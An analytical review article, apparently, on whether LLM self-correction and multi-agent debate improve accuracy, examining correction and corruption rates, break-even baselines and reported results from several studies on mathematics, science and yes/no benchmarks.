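# Do findings on AI self-correction and debate hold beyond mathematics benchmarks?

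## Revision protocols and the benchmarks they were tested on

Large language models often get their first answer wrong, and a common remedy is to have them check it. Users do this by typing "check your answer", and developers build the step into software, so that a model criticises its draft, or several copies of a model compare drafts, before anyone sees a result. Since 2023 researchers have been measuring whether this helps, mostly on school mathematics and multiple-choice questions. But developers use it on code, plans, essays and research reports, which have no answer key.

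*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes two exchanges in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, was asked to check its answer to a math word problem. In the first problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, yogurts cost five dollars for four, and the model had to work out what he spends in 30 days. It correctly answered 75 dollars. When told to "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer," it replied that it had made a mistake, worked out that a pack of four lasts two days, multiplied the daily cost by the number of packs, and settled on 37.50. On the second problem, about gift bags for a party, the same request led it to change a wrong answer of 18 dollars to the correct 24. The two results cancel out. Judging whether checking helps across a few hundred problems requires counting outcomes, and the conclusion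 depends a good deal on which outcomes are counted.

A *revision protocol* is a fixed procedure in which further model calls check a model's first output and possibly change it. It includes the wording of the request and the rule for choosing the final answer. That rule can largely determine the result. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, examined a run in which OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, got 533 of 1,319 mathematics problems right both before and after review, and no answer switched between right and wrong. The model had voted to keep 869 of its answers, and the software kept another 432 by default.

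The yogurt case is an example of *intrinsic self-correction*, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer with no outside information. Other protocols add steps or information. In *debate*, several models or several copies of one model answer the same question, read each other's answers and answer again. In *chain-of-verification*, a model writes short questions about the claims in its draft, answers them, and uses the answers to rewrite the draft. In *retrieval-augmented critique*, the system searches for outside documents relevant to the draft, and the model revises what they contradict. An *agent as judge* is a model, often able to open files or run tools, that examines a piece of work and returns a verdict or a criticism for the next attempt. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that verdicts can be used to measure how often the judge is mistaken, but they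 don't change the answer until a later call acts on them.

Most of the careful measurements come from *extractive tasks*, whose final answer is a number, a letter or a short expression that a script can extract from the text and compare with a key. The key is a *binary ground truth*, meaning that every output counts as either right or wrong. GSM8K, the most popular benchmark in this literature, has a test set of 1,319 grade-school word problems, each with a single number as its answer.

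### Four outcomes

When answers are graded before and after revision, each question falls into one of four groups: right both times, wrong both times, corrected (wrong to right), or corrupted (right to wrong). The net change in score is the number of corrections minus the number of corruptions.

It is more useful to turn these counts into rates. The *correction rate*, c, is the share of initially wrong outputs that revision makes right. The *corruption rate*, γ, is the share of initially right outputs that revision makes wrong; some papers call it harm, damage or regression. If p is the share of answers that were right to begin with, then

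change in accuracy = (1 − p) × c − p × γ.

This follows from arithmetic and holds exactly for any set of questions graded both before and after revision. A single net figure is not very informative, because very different pairs of c and γ can produce the same one.

Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, lost 1.1 points of accuracy when it reviewed its answers to BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes/no questions about short passages. By Zhang's counts, it corrected 122 wrong answers but changed 159 right answers to wrong ones. The net loss alone would be a reason to drop the review step, but the counts show 122 corrections that might be worth trying to keep.

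Gains can hide damage too. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K in the same study, and along the way it spoiled 44 of the 230 answers it had got right, or 19.1% of them. I'd treat that gain with some caution, one might add, but the reason is in the starting score:

Because 17.4% is so low, part of the improvement may come from the second prompt getting the model to give a number the script could read. Zhang checked and found that the way a script extracts answers can change these figures.

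### The debate result and the reply to it

Du, Li and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known positive result in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, which circulated in 2023 before appearing at a conference. They ran three copies of GPT-3.5 on the same question, showed each copy the others' answers, and asked for an updated response. They did this for two rounds and took the majority answer if the copies still disagreed. Accuracy rose from 67.0% for a single copy to 81.8% on arithmetic expressions with six numbers, and from 77.0% to 85.0% on GSM8K. Sometimes the copies reached the correct answer even though all of them started out wrong. When asked for 8+14×15+20−3×26, they first gave 236, −214 and 210, but after one exchange all three gave the correct answer, 160.

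Because several answers are better than one even without discussion, Du and colleagues also tested a plain majority vote over independent answers, which scored 75.0% on arithmetic and 81.0% on GSM8K. Debate scored higher on both, but on GSM8K its lead was four points and the two scores had margins of error of 3.5 and 3.9.

The vote also used fewer answers than debate did. Huang and colleagues reran the experiment on the whole GSM8K test set with the same number of responses for each method. Two rounds of debate among three copies of the model, which produce nine responses, scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%. A single response scored 76.7%, so debate helped, but less than voting. This kind of voting requires answers that a script can tally, which is easy when the answers are numbers.

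Huang and colleagues focused mainly on self-correction by a single model. Papers on two earlier methods, RCI and Reflexion, had reported large gains from it. RCI's gains were about 7 points on GSM8K and 15 on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options per question. Huang and colleagues noticed that the experimenters had used the answer key to decide when to stop. The loop ended if the current answer matched the key, so the model never had a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

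Huang and colleagues also found gains when they used the answer key, with GPT-3.5 rising from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Without the key, the same model fell to 38.1% after one round of review and was at 41.8% after two. The key alone could account for most of the gain. If the model had simply picked at random among its untried options whenever the key showed its answer was wrong, two tries would have corrected half of the wrong answers (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3) and raised accuracy to 87.9%.

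Asking a model to "find problems with your answer" may imply that there are problems. Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral requests on GPT-4-Turbo, including one that began by assuming the answer "could be either correct or incorrect". Its GSM8K score fell from 91.5% to between 90.0% and 91.0%, depending on the wording. The smallest of these losses is one question out of 200, so it is safer to conclude that review failed to help this model than that it hurt.

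The published totals for GPT-4 only partly determine how many answers it corrected and how many it corrupted. On a sample of 200 GSM8K questions, it got 191 right at first and 183 right after one round of unaided review. When the experimenters used the answer key to decide which answers to revise, it got 195 right. Reitich calculates the possible numbers of corrections and corruptions from these totals. After unaided review there were eight fewer right answers, so corruptions outnumbered corrections by eight. Only nine answers had been wrong, so there were at most nine corrections and between 8 and 17 corruptions. With the key there could be no corruptions, so the gain of four means exactly four corrections.

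| GPT-4, 200 questions | Unaided review, fewest corruptions | Unaided review, most corruptions | Revision guided by the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right stays right | 183 | 174 | 191 |
| Right becomes wrong | 8 | 17 | 0 |
| Wrong becomes right | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Wrong stays wrong | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Right at the end | 183 | 183 | 195 |

The corruption rate is therefore between 4.2% and 8.9%, and the correction rate could be anything from zero to 100%. Unaided review may have made about twelve correct answers wrong, if it also corrected four answers as the guided run did. The totals don't establish this, because the guided procedure allowed up to two rounds and the model's outputs were partly random.

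### When self-correction works

By 2024, papers disagreed about whether self-correction works. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed them and traced much of the disagreement to how the experiments were designed. Some used the answer key, as RCI and Reflexion did. Others began with a needlessly weak prompt, so improvements credited to revision came from instructions the model should have had from the start.

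Huang and colleagues had already found an example of this in a writing task, where a model must use 20 to 30 given words in a passage. The original study, Self-Refine, reported that revision raised the share of words covered from 44% to 67%. But its first prompt did not clearly require the model to use all the words. When Huang and colleagues made this requirement explicit, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% on its first attempt, and revision lowered coverage to 75.1%.

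After setting such cases aside, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which a prompted model reliably corrected itself on general tasks using only its own feedback. They attribute this to poor feedback, because models can usually repair a fault once something reliable has pointed to it but are bad at finding faults themselves. Self-correction should then work where faults are easy to find, and the survey's exceptions fit this. A model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name separately, which is easier than producing the list. When a model writes a program, the computer can run it and report any errors. Training on examples of feedback also helps, although many of these studies needed more than 100,000 examples.

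According to the survey, a comparison can also be unfair when only the revision step uses outside information. RARR, an early system for retrieval-augmented critique, searches the web when it revises but not when it writes the first answer. Its final answers may well be better, but comparing them with the first answers can't separate the benefit of revising from the benefit of searching.

Kamoi and colleagues mainly covered work up to May 2024, and they noted that OpenAI had since released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to recognise its own mistakes. Newer evidence is more mixed than the 2023 results. Across the 29 open models in Zhang's study, review lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 model settings on BoolQ, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. It is therefore too strong to say that self-correction generally makes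 answers worse, even on tasks with an answer key.

### Benchmarks that are easy to mark

The convenience of automatic marking has shaped this evidence. Huang and colleagues added formatting instructions to their prompts to make automatic marking more precise. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, used a script that takes the last number or boxed expression in a response, checks whether it differs from the previous answer, and compares it with the answer key. Automatic marking needs some care even in mathematics, because a strict script will treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers.

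Some evidence suggests that the form of the answer matters. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six models the same questions in multiple-choice and free-form versions. With multiple choice, the models rarely changed their answers over repeated rounds of review, and wrong first choices mostly stayed wrong. With free-form answers, they made far more changes, often for the better in early rounds and increasingly for the worse in later ones. Format can't fully explain when models change their answers, though, because GPT-3.5's collapse on CommonSenseQA also happened with multiple-choice questions. The wording of the request probably matters too. The free-form version was also still an extractive task, since each prompt asked for a final answer in a set place and the researchers marked it against a reference.

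Essays and research reports are even less like mathematics benchmarks, and it isn't obvious whether self-correction would work better or worse on them. Huang and colleagues suggest that models may judge the tone or safety of a response better than they judge a chain of reasoning, and Kamoi and colleagues expect that intrinsic self-correction works well on some unexplored tasks. If so, the mathematics results could understate how well it works for some kinds of writing. But a long report also has many more good passages that a reviser could damage, and no script will detect the damage.

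Nilayam and colleagues found that changed answers were wrong more often than right throughout their mathematics and science tests. They leave open whether the pattern extends to chain-of-verification, retrieval-augmented critique and agents as judges, or to open-ended writing and code with several correct solutions. They add that their main claim may need recalibrating where answers are less clearly right or wrong.

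## What the mathematics experiments found, and what their numbers imply

A review step can lower a strong model's accuracy more than a weak one's. A model that gets most questions right has few wrong answers to fix and many right ones that review could change, so even a fairly careful reviewer can lower its score. The change in accuracy is (1 − p) × c − p × γ, where p is the initial accuracy, c the correction rate and γ the corruption rate, so review raises accuracy only when γ is below c × (1 − p) / p.

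### The break-even baseline

Corrections and corruptions cancel out when (1 − p) × c equals p × γ. Solving for p gives the *break-even baseline*:

p = c / (c + γ).

A review step with these two rates raises the score of a model that starts below the baseline and lowers the score of a model that starts above it. Rearranging the equation gives c/γ = p/(1 − p), which is the number of right answers for every wrong one. At 75% accuracy there are three right answers for every wrong one, so c has to be three times γ to keep the score the same. At 95% it has to be 19 times γ. Reitich adds that, because c can't exceed 100%, no correction rate at 95% accuracy can make up for a corruption rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%.

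In Zhang's study, Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ each corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers. The 70B model changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 19.1% for the 8B model, yet it lost accuracy while the 8B model gained. This is because the 70B model started at 89.3% accuracy, just above its break-even baseline of 86.5%, while the 8B model started at 17.4%, far below its baseline of 64.7%.

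Measurements of c and γ from one setting can predict what review will do elsewhere only if the rates stay the same, and often they don't. Reitich had two small open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, solve the same 500 arithmetic problems, then gave each one the other's worked solution and had it solve the problems again. Llama 3.2 fell from 83.8% to 67.4%, because it fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones. Mistral rose from 34.6% to 85.2%, fixing 263 of 327 and spoiling 10 of 173. So the same procedure on the same problems had a corruption rate of 27.2% for Llama 3.2 and 5.8% for Mistral.

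Predictions also depend on the mix of questions. Reitich's arithmetic problems had five levels of nesting, and rates pooled over all five could predict badly when the proportions of the levels changed. Using separate rates for each level reduced the error on average. A break-even baseline is therefore specific to one model, one procedure and one set of questions, and a developer who wants to use one has to measure it on questions like those the system will face.

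### What "Detection Without Correction" measured

Nilayam and colleagues tested five models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, and the open model gpt-oss-120b; Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash; and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, a very small open model. They used four benchmarks but did not test every model on all of them. Besides GSM8K, they used 262 of the harder problems from MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems; GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each; and the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

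The debate experiments followed the procedure of Du and colleagues, with three copies of a model debating over five rounds. The self-correction experiments used two passes, in which the model answered and then reviewed its answer once. Almost all the experiments were run three times with randomness set as low as possible, and Gemini's option to reason at length before answering was switched off.

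Nilayam and colleagues' script counts a "detection" whenever an answer differs from the one before it. If the new answer is wrong, the script also counts a miscorrection, whether or not the old answer was right. It skips a comparison when it can't find an answer in one of the two responses. The term "detection" overstates what a changed answer shows, since a model may change its answer because it noticed a mistake or because it made one while redoing the sum. The researchers acknowledge that their script can't distinguish these cases.

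These were the results for debate, where "changed" means the share of round-to-round comparisons in which the answer differed:

| Model and benchmark | First round | Last round | Change in points | Changed | Wrong after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 42.0% | 33.0% | −9.0 | 11.9% | 93.7% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, MATH-500 (hard) | 67.4% | 66.2% | −1.2 | 13.4% | 80.3% |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-500 (hard) | 75.9% | 74.9% | −1.0 | 9.2% | 78.7% |
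| GPT-4.1, GPQA Diamond | 66.4% | 66.4% | 0.0 | 8.4% | 66.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, MATH-500 (hard) | 80.2% | 80.6% | +0.4 | 3.1% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MATH-500 (hard) | 79.4% | 81.3% | +1.8 | 1.3% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPQA Diamond | 68.6% | 74.1% | +5.4 | 1.7% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4.1, AIME | 36.7% | 45.2% | +8.5 | 21.0% | 84.2% |

The self-correction experiments added six combinations of model and benchmark with enough changed answers to analyse, making 14 in all. In all 14, more than half of the changed answers were wrong, with figures ranging from 53% to 94%. For 13 of them, the entire 95% confidence interval was above 50%. Those intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat repeated runs and rounds on the same problem as independent.

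The rate at which models changed their answers varied far more, from 1.3% to 21.0% of comparisons in debate, and depended on both the model and the difficulty of the questions. GPT-4.1 changed its answers about seven times as often as Gemini on the hard MATH-500 problems and about five times as often on GPQA Diamond, although their first-round scores were similar. GPT-4.1 also changed more answers when the models reviewed their own work on GPQA Diamond, at 21.7% compared with 5.2% for Gemini.

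Debate barely changed accuracy on easy questions. Nilayam and colleagues repeated the debate on 100 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark on which Du and colleagues had found a gain with GPT-3.5. GPT-4.1 went from 91.3% to 90.7%, and GPT-4.1-mini began and ended at 93.3%. Nilayam and colleagues suggest that the models had too few wrong answers to fix. This is plausible, but a small effect would not show up in a single run on 100 problems anyway.

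### Most changes can be wrong while the score rises

Nilayam and colleagues predict from these rates that more agents, more rounds or more passes "cannot improve expected accuracy" unless the miscorrection rate changes, because each changed answer is expected to be wrong.

A high miscorrection rate doesn't necessarily mean a lower score. The rate combines changes from right to wrong, which lower the score, with changes from one wrong answer to another, which don't affect it. The score also depends on how many wrong answers the model changes to right ones.

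GPT-4.1 on AIME is the clearest example. It had the biggest gain in the table, 8.5 points, with a miscorrection rate of 84%. It changed its answer 431 times, and 68 of the new answers were right. Each round had 540 answers (60 problems, three copies, three runs), so 8.5 points is about 46 more right answers at the end than at the start. For the net gain to be 46 rather than 68, about 22 changes must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The other 341 or so replaced one wrong answer with another. These counts are approximate because the script skipped about 105 of the 2,160 comparisons.

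Nilayam and colleagues suggest that gains like this come from majority voting among the copies. However, the reported scores seem to be averages over individual answers. A final score of 45.19% is impossible with 180 majority votes but matches 244 correct answers out of 540. So the individual copies improved before any vote, perhaps by adopting each other's answers.

Changes help on balance if more of the changed answers are right afterwards than were right beforehand. For GPT-4.1 on AIME, about 16% of changed answers were right afterwards and about 5% beforehand. The miscorrection rate shows only what share were right afterwards. If it is below one half, more than half of the changed answers ended up right, so fewer than half can have been right beforehand and the changes must have helped. If it is above one half, the changes may have helped or hurt.

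Gemini's gain on GPQA Diamond has a different explanation. The rise of 5.4 points corresponds to about 97 answers, but only 54 of Gemini's changed answers were right. So at least 43 of the extra right answers must have come from comparisons the script skipped, probably because Gemini's earlier response had no answer the script could read. Putting the answer in a box on a second attempt is useful, but it isn't evidence that debate improved the reasoning.

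### How many right answers were spoiled

To infer harm from miscorrections, we would also need to know how many of them began as right answers. Nilayam and colleagues say few did, with fewer than 2% of all detections starting from a right answer, but their other figures contradict this.

When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to GPQA Diamond, it changed 126 of them, or 21.65% of those the script could compare. Of the new answers, 83 (65.87%) were wrong and 43 were right. The score fell by 2.02 points, a loss of 12 answers out of 594 (198 questions over three runs). For the score to fall by 12 answers despite 43 corrections, about 55 of the changes, or 44%, must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. If fewer than 2% of the changes had done so, that would be two at most, and the score should have risen by about 41 answers, or seven points.

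Responses without a readable answer are too few to explain the difference. The reported rate of change implies that the script compared 582 answers and skipped 12. If all 12 were right answers that became unreadable, the model spoiled 43 right answers, or 34% of its changes. If all 12 went the other way, it spoiled 67, or 53%. Nilayam and colleagues give 6% as a general limit for unreadable responses. Even that would cover only about 36 answers, and closing the gap would take more than 50.

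The debate results have the same problem. Llama-3.2-1B changed its answer 426 times on GSM8K, only 27 of the new answers were right, and its score dropped nine points. If only 2% of the changed answers had been right before the change, the model would have lost about eight right answers, far too few to explain that drop. The 2% may come from a narrower definition than the one in the text, but it can't be the share of changed answers that were originally right. An appendix describes how two people sorted a sample of 50 right-to-wrong changes by likely cause. They agreed on 72% and disagreed most often about whether the model had doubted itself or made a slip while recalculating.

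This alters the diagnosis for GPT-4.1. On GPQA Diamond, it changed about 71 wrong answers and got 43 of them right, or 61% (between 52% and 73%, depending on the skipped answers). That is a good record on questions it had just failed, and it doesn't fit "detection without correction", which suggests a model that can detect an error but can't find the right answer. GPT-4.1 lost points because it also changed right answers. It spoiled about 14% of those and fixed about 22% of its wrong answers. At those rates, revision lowers accuracy if the baseline is above 61%, and GPT-4.1 started at 66.5%. The most useful improvement here would be a way to make it leave more of its right answers alone.

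### Why the number of possible answers matters

On yes/no questions, changing a wrong answer always corrects it, and changing a right one always makes it wrong. The score therefore falls when more than half of the changes are from right to wrong. This happened to Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, where 57% of the changes were from right to wrong.

With four options, the break-even miscorrection rate for random switching moves to 75%. Suppose a model changes 100 answers, 25 of which were right, and picks each new option at random from the other three. All 25 right answers become wrong, and a third of the 75 wrong ones, or 25, become right. The score stays the same, even though 75 of the 100 changed answers are now wrong. With k options, random switching breaks even at a miscorrection rate of (k − 1)/k.

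| Form of the answer | Chance that a random switch from a wrong answer is wrong | Miscorrection rate at which random switching breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0% | 50% |
| Four options | 66.7% | 75% |
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Models usually do better than random switching, which lowers the miscorrection rate at which they break even. Let s be the share of changed wrong answers that become right. For every wrong answer it changes, a model gains s right answers on average, so it breaks even if it also changes s right answers to wrong ones. Of these 1 + s changed answers, one ends up wrong (1 − s that stayed wrong and s that became wrong), so the break-even miscorrection rate is 1/(1 + s). This rate is lowest, at 50%, when the model always finds the right answer when it changes a wrong one (s = 1).

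Miscorrection rates from different benchmarks therefore aren't comparable. GPT-4.1 had a higher rate in debate on AIME (84%) than in self-correction on GPQA Diamond (66%), but its AIME result was better relative to random guessing. When it changed a wrong answer on AIME, it found the right one about 17% of the time, while a random guess would succeed about once in a thousand tries. On GPQA Diamond, it succeeded 61% of the time, while a guess among the other three options would succeed 33% of the time.

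### Telling a model that its answer is wrong

A model may fail to improve its answers because it can't identify which ones are wrong, or because it can identify them but can't find better ones. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, tried to separate these two problems by telling models whether their first answers were correct. They used MalAlgoQA, a set of 709 questions. Each question gives a mathematics problem, an answer that may be wrong, and four lines of reasoning, and the model has to choose the reasoning that leads to that answer.

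If the model chose wrongly, the experimenters told it that its answer was incorrect and asked for another, without revealing the right one. If it chose correctly, they told it so and asked it to "confirm or reconsider". They averaged the results over ten runs.

| Model | First answers right | Gain over unaided review, in points | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 75.0% | 3.5 | 17.1% |
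| Llama-3.1-405B | 77.6% | 5.9 | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 7.4 | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 6.5 | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 1.1 | 41.3% |

The gains of 1.1 to 7.4 points are measured against unaided review, which had lowered most of the scores, so they are larger than the gains over the first answers. Compared with its first answers, GPT-4o gained 6.4 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 4.3. Some of the benefit over unaided review also came from telling the models when an answer was correct, after which they kept at least 97% of their right answers. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of telling a model that it is wrong.

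For comparison with the last column, a model that ruled out its first choice and guessed at random from the other three would fix 33.3% of its wrong answers. GPT-4o did almost exactly as well as that. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did somewhat better, and the other two did about half as well as guessing, so they must often have repeated their first choice or moved to another wrong one. On a four-option question, being told that an answer is wrong helps even a model with no idea of the right answer, because it removes one of the options. It would barely help the same model on AIME, and the gains probably don't carry over to tasks without a short list of options.

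DeepSeek-R1 was the strongest of the five and fixed the largest share of its errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports the opposite pattern when models correct themselves without help. GPT-3.5 and a Claude model fixed their mistakes 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper's explanation is that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to fix. Both findings could be true, since telling a model which answers are wrong changes the task. But if weaker models made shallower errors, we would expect Llama and Mistral to have done better than guessing once they knew which answers were wrong.

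Without help, the models could partly distinguish their wrong answers from their right ones. On MalAlgoQA, they changed wrong answers at 3 to 21 times the rate of right ones. But DeepSeek-R1 had 18 right answers for every wrong one, so it would need a ratio above 18 to change more wrong answers than right ones.

### Is review just answering again?

Tao and colleagues argue that when a model reviews its answer without help, it is in effect answering the question again. To test this, they had each model answer again ten times when shown its first answer and ten times when not. On MalAlgoQA, four of the five models scored about the same either way, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly worse when shown its first answer.

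Their table contains one statistically significant improvement from seeing the first answer, although they write that there were none. On TISER, a set of free-form questions about the timing of events, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.8% with its first answer in view and 53.0% without (p ≈ 0.002). The gain is small, it is the only such improvement in 15 comparisons, and another language model marked the answers, but chance is not a very good explanation for it.

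Tao and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why review should fail. The model's first answer came from the question, so rereading that answer adds no information about the right answer that the question didn't already contain. This is correct, but a model doesn't use all the information in a question on its first attempt, and with more steps it can work out something it had missed. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their information measure is only another way of expressing changes in accuracy or error, so it can't serve as separate evidence for the theory.

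The damage was clearer on a task with a less definite answer. Models read 908 film reviews and guessed the rating, from 1 to 10, that went with each. Their guesses were scored by mean squared error, so if the true rating was 8, a guess of 3 added much more error than a guess of 7. The review procedure increased the error of all five models, by between 5.1% and 29.2%. Human annotators following the same procedure reduced their error by 17.8% on average, and on MalAlgoQA they improved from 83.0% to 88.0%.

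The wording of the review prompt explains part of this. It attributed the earlier rating to "another annotator", even when the rating was the model's own, and instructed the model to agree or disagree. With a neutral prompt that allowed changes only for a specific error, the models changed far fewer ratings, and the loss was smaller but did not disappear.

### Other instructions and newer models

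Zhang tested wording more systematically by giving 11 open models their own first answers to BoolQ along with one of five review instructions, which ranged from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to switch. Average accuracy fell with all five, but least with a neutral request to double-check. Stronger encouragement to switch added more new errors than corrections.

The differences between models were much bigger. On Corr2Cause, which tests whether models can tell if statements about correlations support a causal claim, review raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score from 56.1% to 83.7% but lowered the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's from 81.7% to 40.4%, so an average over models like these would not describe either one.

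Because the effect of review depends so much on which answers a model revises, Zhang also trained simple classifiers, or "gates", to decide from the first answer whether to ask for a review. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ was 80.8% without review, 72.3% when it reviewed every answer, and 86.0% when it reviewed only those the gate selected. But the gate for Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause left accuracy at 56.1%, missing the entire gain available from review. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't show for every model that the gate was tuned and tested on different questions.

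Unlike Zhang's study, *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) includes commercial models, and it is more favourable to self-correction. When the results were pooled across models, self-correction beat a single answer on every benchmark. Gemini Pro gained only a little on two hard general tests, BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam, possibly because it already checks its work while reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with self-correction at Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue to several words. It replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and because many clues can work, replacing nearly every one discards a lot of good ones.

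Tao and colleagues repeated their unaided review on two later OpenAI models. Over five runs on MalAlgoQA, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2's from 84.2% to 83.1%. They didn't repeat the experiment in which models learn whether they were right, so the fixing rates in the table above come from an older generation of models. Nilayam and colleagues' results may also be out of date, because they deliberately tested models that weren't reasoning at length before answering. A model that does reason at length may have caught its easier mistakes before the review begins.

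### Revising first and voting afterwards

A reviewer that changes some right answers to wrong ones can still be useful if its answers go into a vote. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had four small open models write eight solutions to each problem. Each solution then went through four rounds, in which the model continued or rewrote the reasoning, criticised it and corrected it. They took the most common final answer as the result.

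On MATH500 this beat a plain vote over eight unrevised solutions for all four models. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved the most, from 29.4% to 58.0%. Llama-3.1-8B went from 49.8% to 56.2%, Ministral-8B from 59.2% to 65.8%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has extra training in mathematics, from 79.0% to 81.6%. (Llama-3.1-8B got 46.4% here with a single attempt, which is one more reason to suspect that its 17.4% on Zhang's much easier GSM8K problems had to do with format or length limits.)

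The comparison is uneven because each revised solution takes 13 model calls and each unrevised one takes a single call, so the method uses 104 calls per problem against eight. Bilal and colleagues did not run a plain vote with the same amount of computing. They did find that extra samples mostly repeated the same approaches. On the 2024 AIME problems, going from two samples to 32 raised the average number of distinct lines of reasoning only from about 1.2 to 2.5. This suggests that a plain vote with equal computing wouldn't have caught up, but it doesn't replace running that comparison.

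Most of the gain also remained when Bilal and colleagues removed the explicit critique step. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 55.6% on MATH500 without the step and 58.0% with it. Rewriting the solution several times seems to have mattered more than looking for faults in it. More rounds did not reliably help either. On AMC, another competition set, Ministral-8B with eight solutions per problem scored 45.0% after two rounds and 40.0% after five.

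For some models and rounds, the corrections spoiled more solutions than they fixed, even though the final vote improved. This can happen because correct solutions to a mathematics problem all give the same answer, while wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so a few spoiled solutions seldom win the vote.

Bilal and colleagues print one solution in full as an example of successful criticism. The problem concerns a triangle with AB = BC, so the angles at A and C are equal, and the answer is 28 degrees. The model's first draft used those equal angles and reached 28. In the second round, its critique proposed the equation 124 + x + 90 = 180, which would make the angle negative. The rewritten solution then wrongly treated the angles at B and C as equal, but still reached 28. A script that checks only the final number would mark both solutions correct and miss the error introduced in the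 revision.

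## Debate when answers cannot be counted

In Du and colleagues' debate method, copies of a model answer a question independently, read each other's answers and revise their own. A script then takes the most common answer. Models can exchange and revise essays as easily as answers to math problems, but the script can't pick a most common essay because no two are the same.

How much it matters that answers cannot be counted depends on whether debate helps through discussion or through voting. Where answers can be counted, a script can also take a vote on the first answers, before the copies of the model read each other's. The difference between a single answer and this early vote measures the effect of voting, and the difference between the early and final votes measures the effect of discussion.

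### What talking adds to a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured both effects with five copies of a model on seven benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks were mathematical, and the others covered medicine, formal logic, common sense (two sets) and people's preferences between chatbot replies. These were the average scores for two small open models when every copy could read every other copy's answer:

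| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting added 4.9 points for Qwen and 10.4 for Llama, but two rounds of debate then lowered each model's score by about three points. Two rounds among five copies also require 15 responses, compared with five for a plain vote. Debate brought no gain and almost no loss for a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. On GSM8K, it scored 75.7% with one copy, 94.3% with a vote and 94.0% with two rounds of debate.

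With the smaller Qwen model, debate's average fell below the vote's because of the mathematics benchmarks. Debate scored 23 points below the vote on arithmetic and five points below it on GSM8K, but it matched or beat the vote on the other five benchmarks, by at most 2.7 points. One of those leads, on formal logic, is doubtful because Choi and colleagues report two scores for the same debate, one above the vote's and one below. With Llama, the vote was ahead on five of the seven benchmarks, including three outside mathematics. Debate clearly hurt Qwen's arithmetic, but these results don't establish that it lowers scores in general.

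Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, made the same comparison with groups of three. They used GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B in ten combinations, some with three copies of one model and some mixed. Each group answered 100 questions from each benchmark five times, with two rounds of debate. MMLU, the second benchmark in the table, is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

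| Benchmark | Groups that did worse after debate | Average change in points | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonSenseQA | 10 of 10 | −3.4 | −8.0 to −0.8 |
| MMLU | 7 of 10 | −3.4 | −12.0 to +5.6 |
| GSM8K | 4 of 10 | +0.3 | −6.8 to +4.4 |

Debate did best here on grade-school mathematics, where Du and colleagues had reported one of their original gains, and worst on common sense, which Wynn and colleagues chose because earlier work on debate had not covered it. If that pattern held generally, mathematics results would overstate how well debate works elsewhere. But Choi and colleagues' results for Qwen suggest the opposite. The choice of models may matter more than the subject. The largest loss was on MMLU, where a group of one Llama and two Mistral copies fell from 40.0% to 28.0%, while three copies of GPT-4o-mini changed by less than a percentage point on every benchmark.

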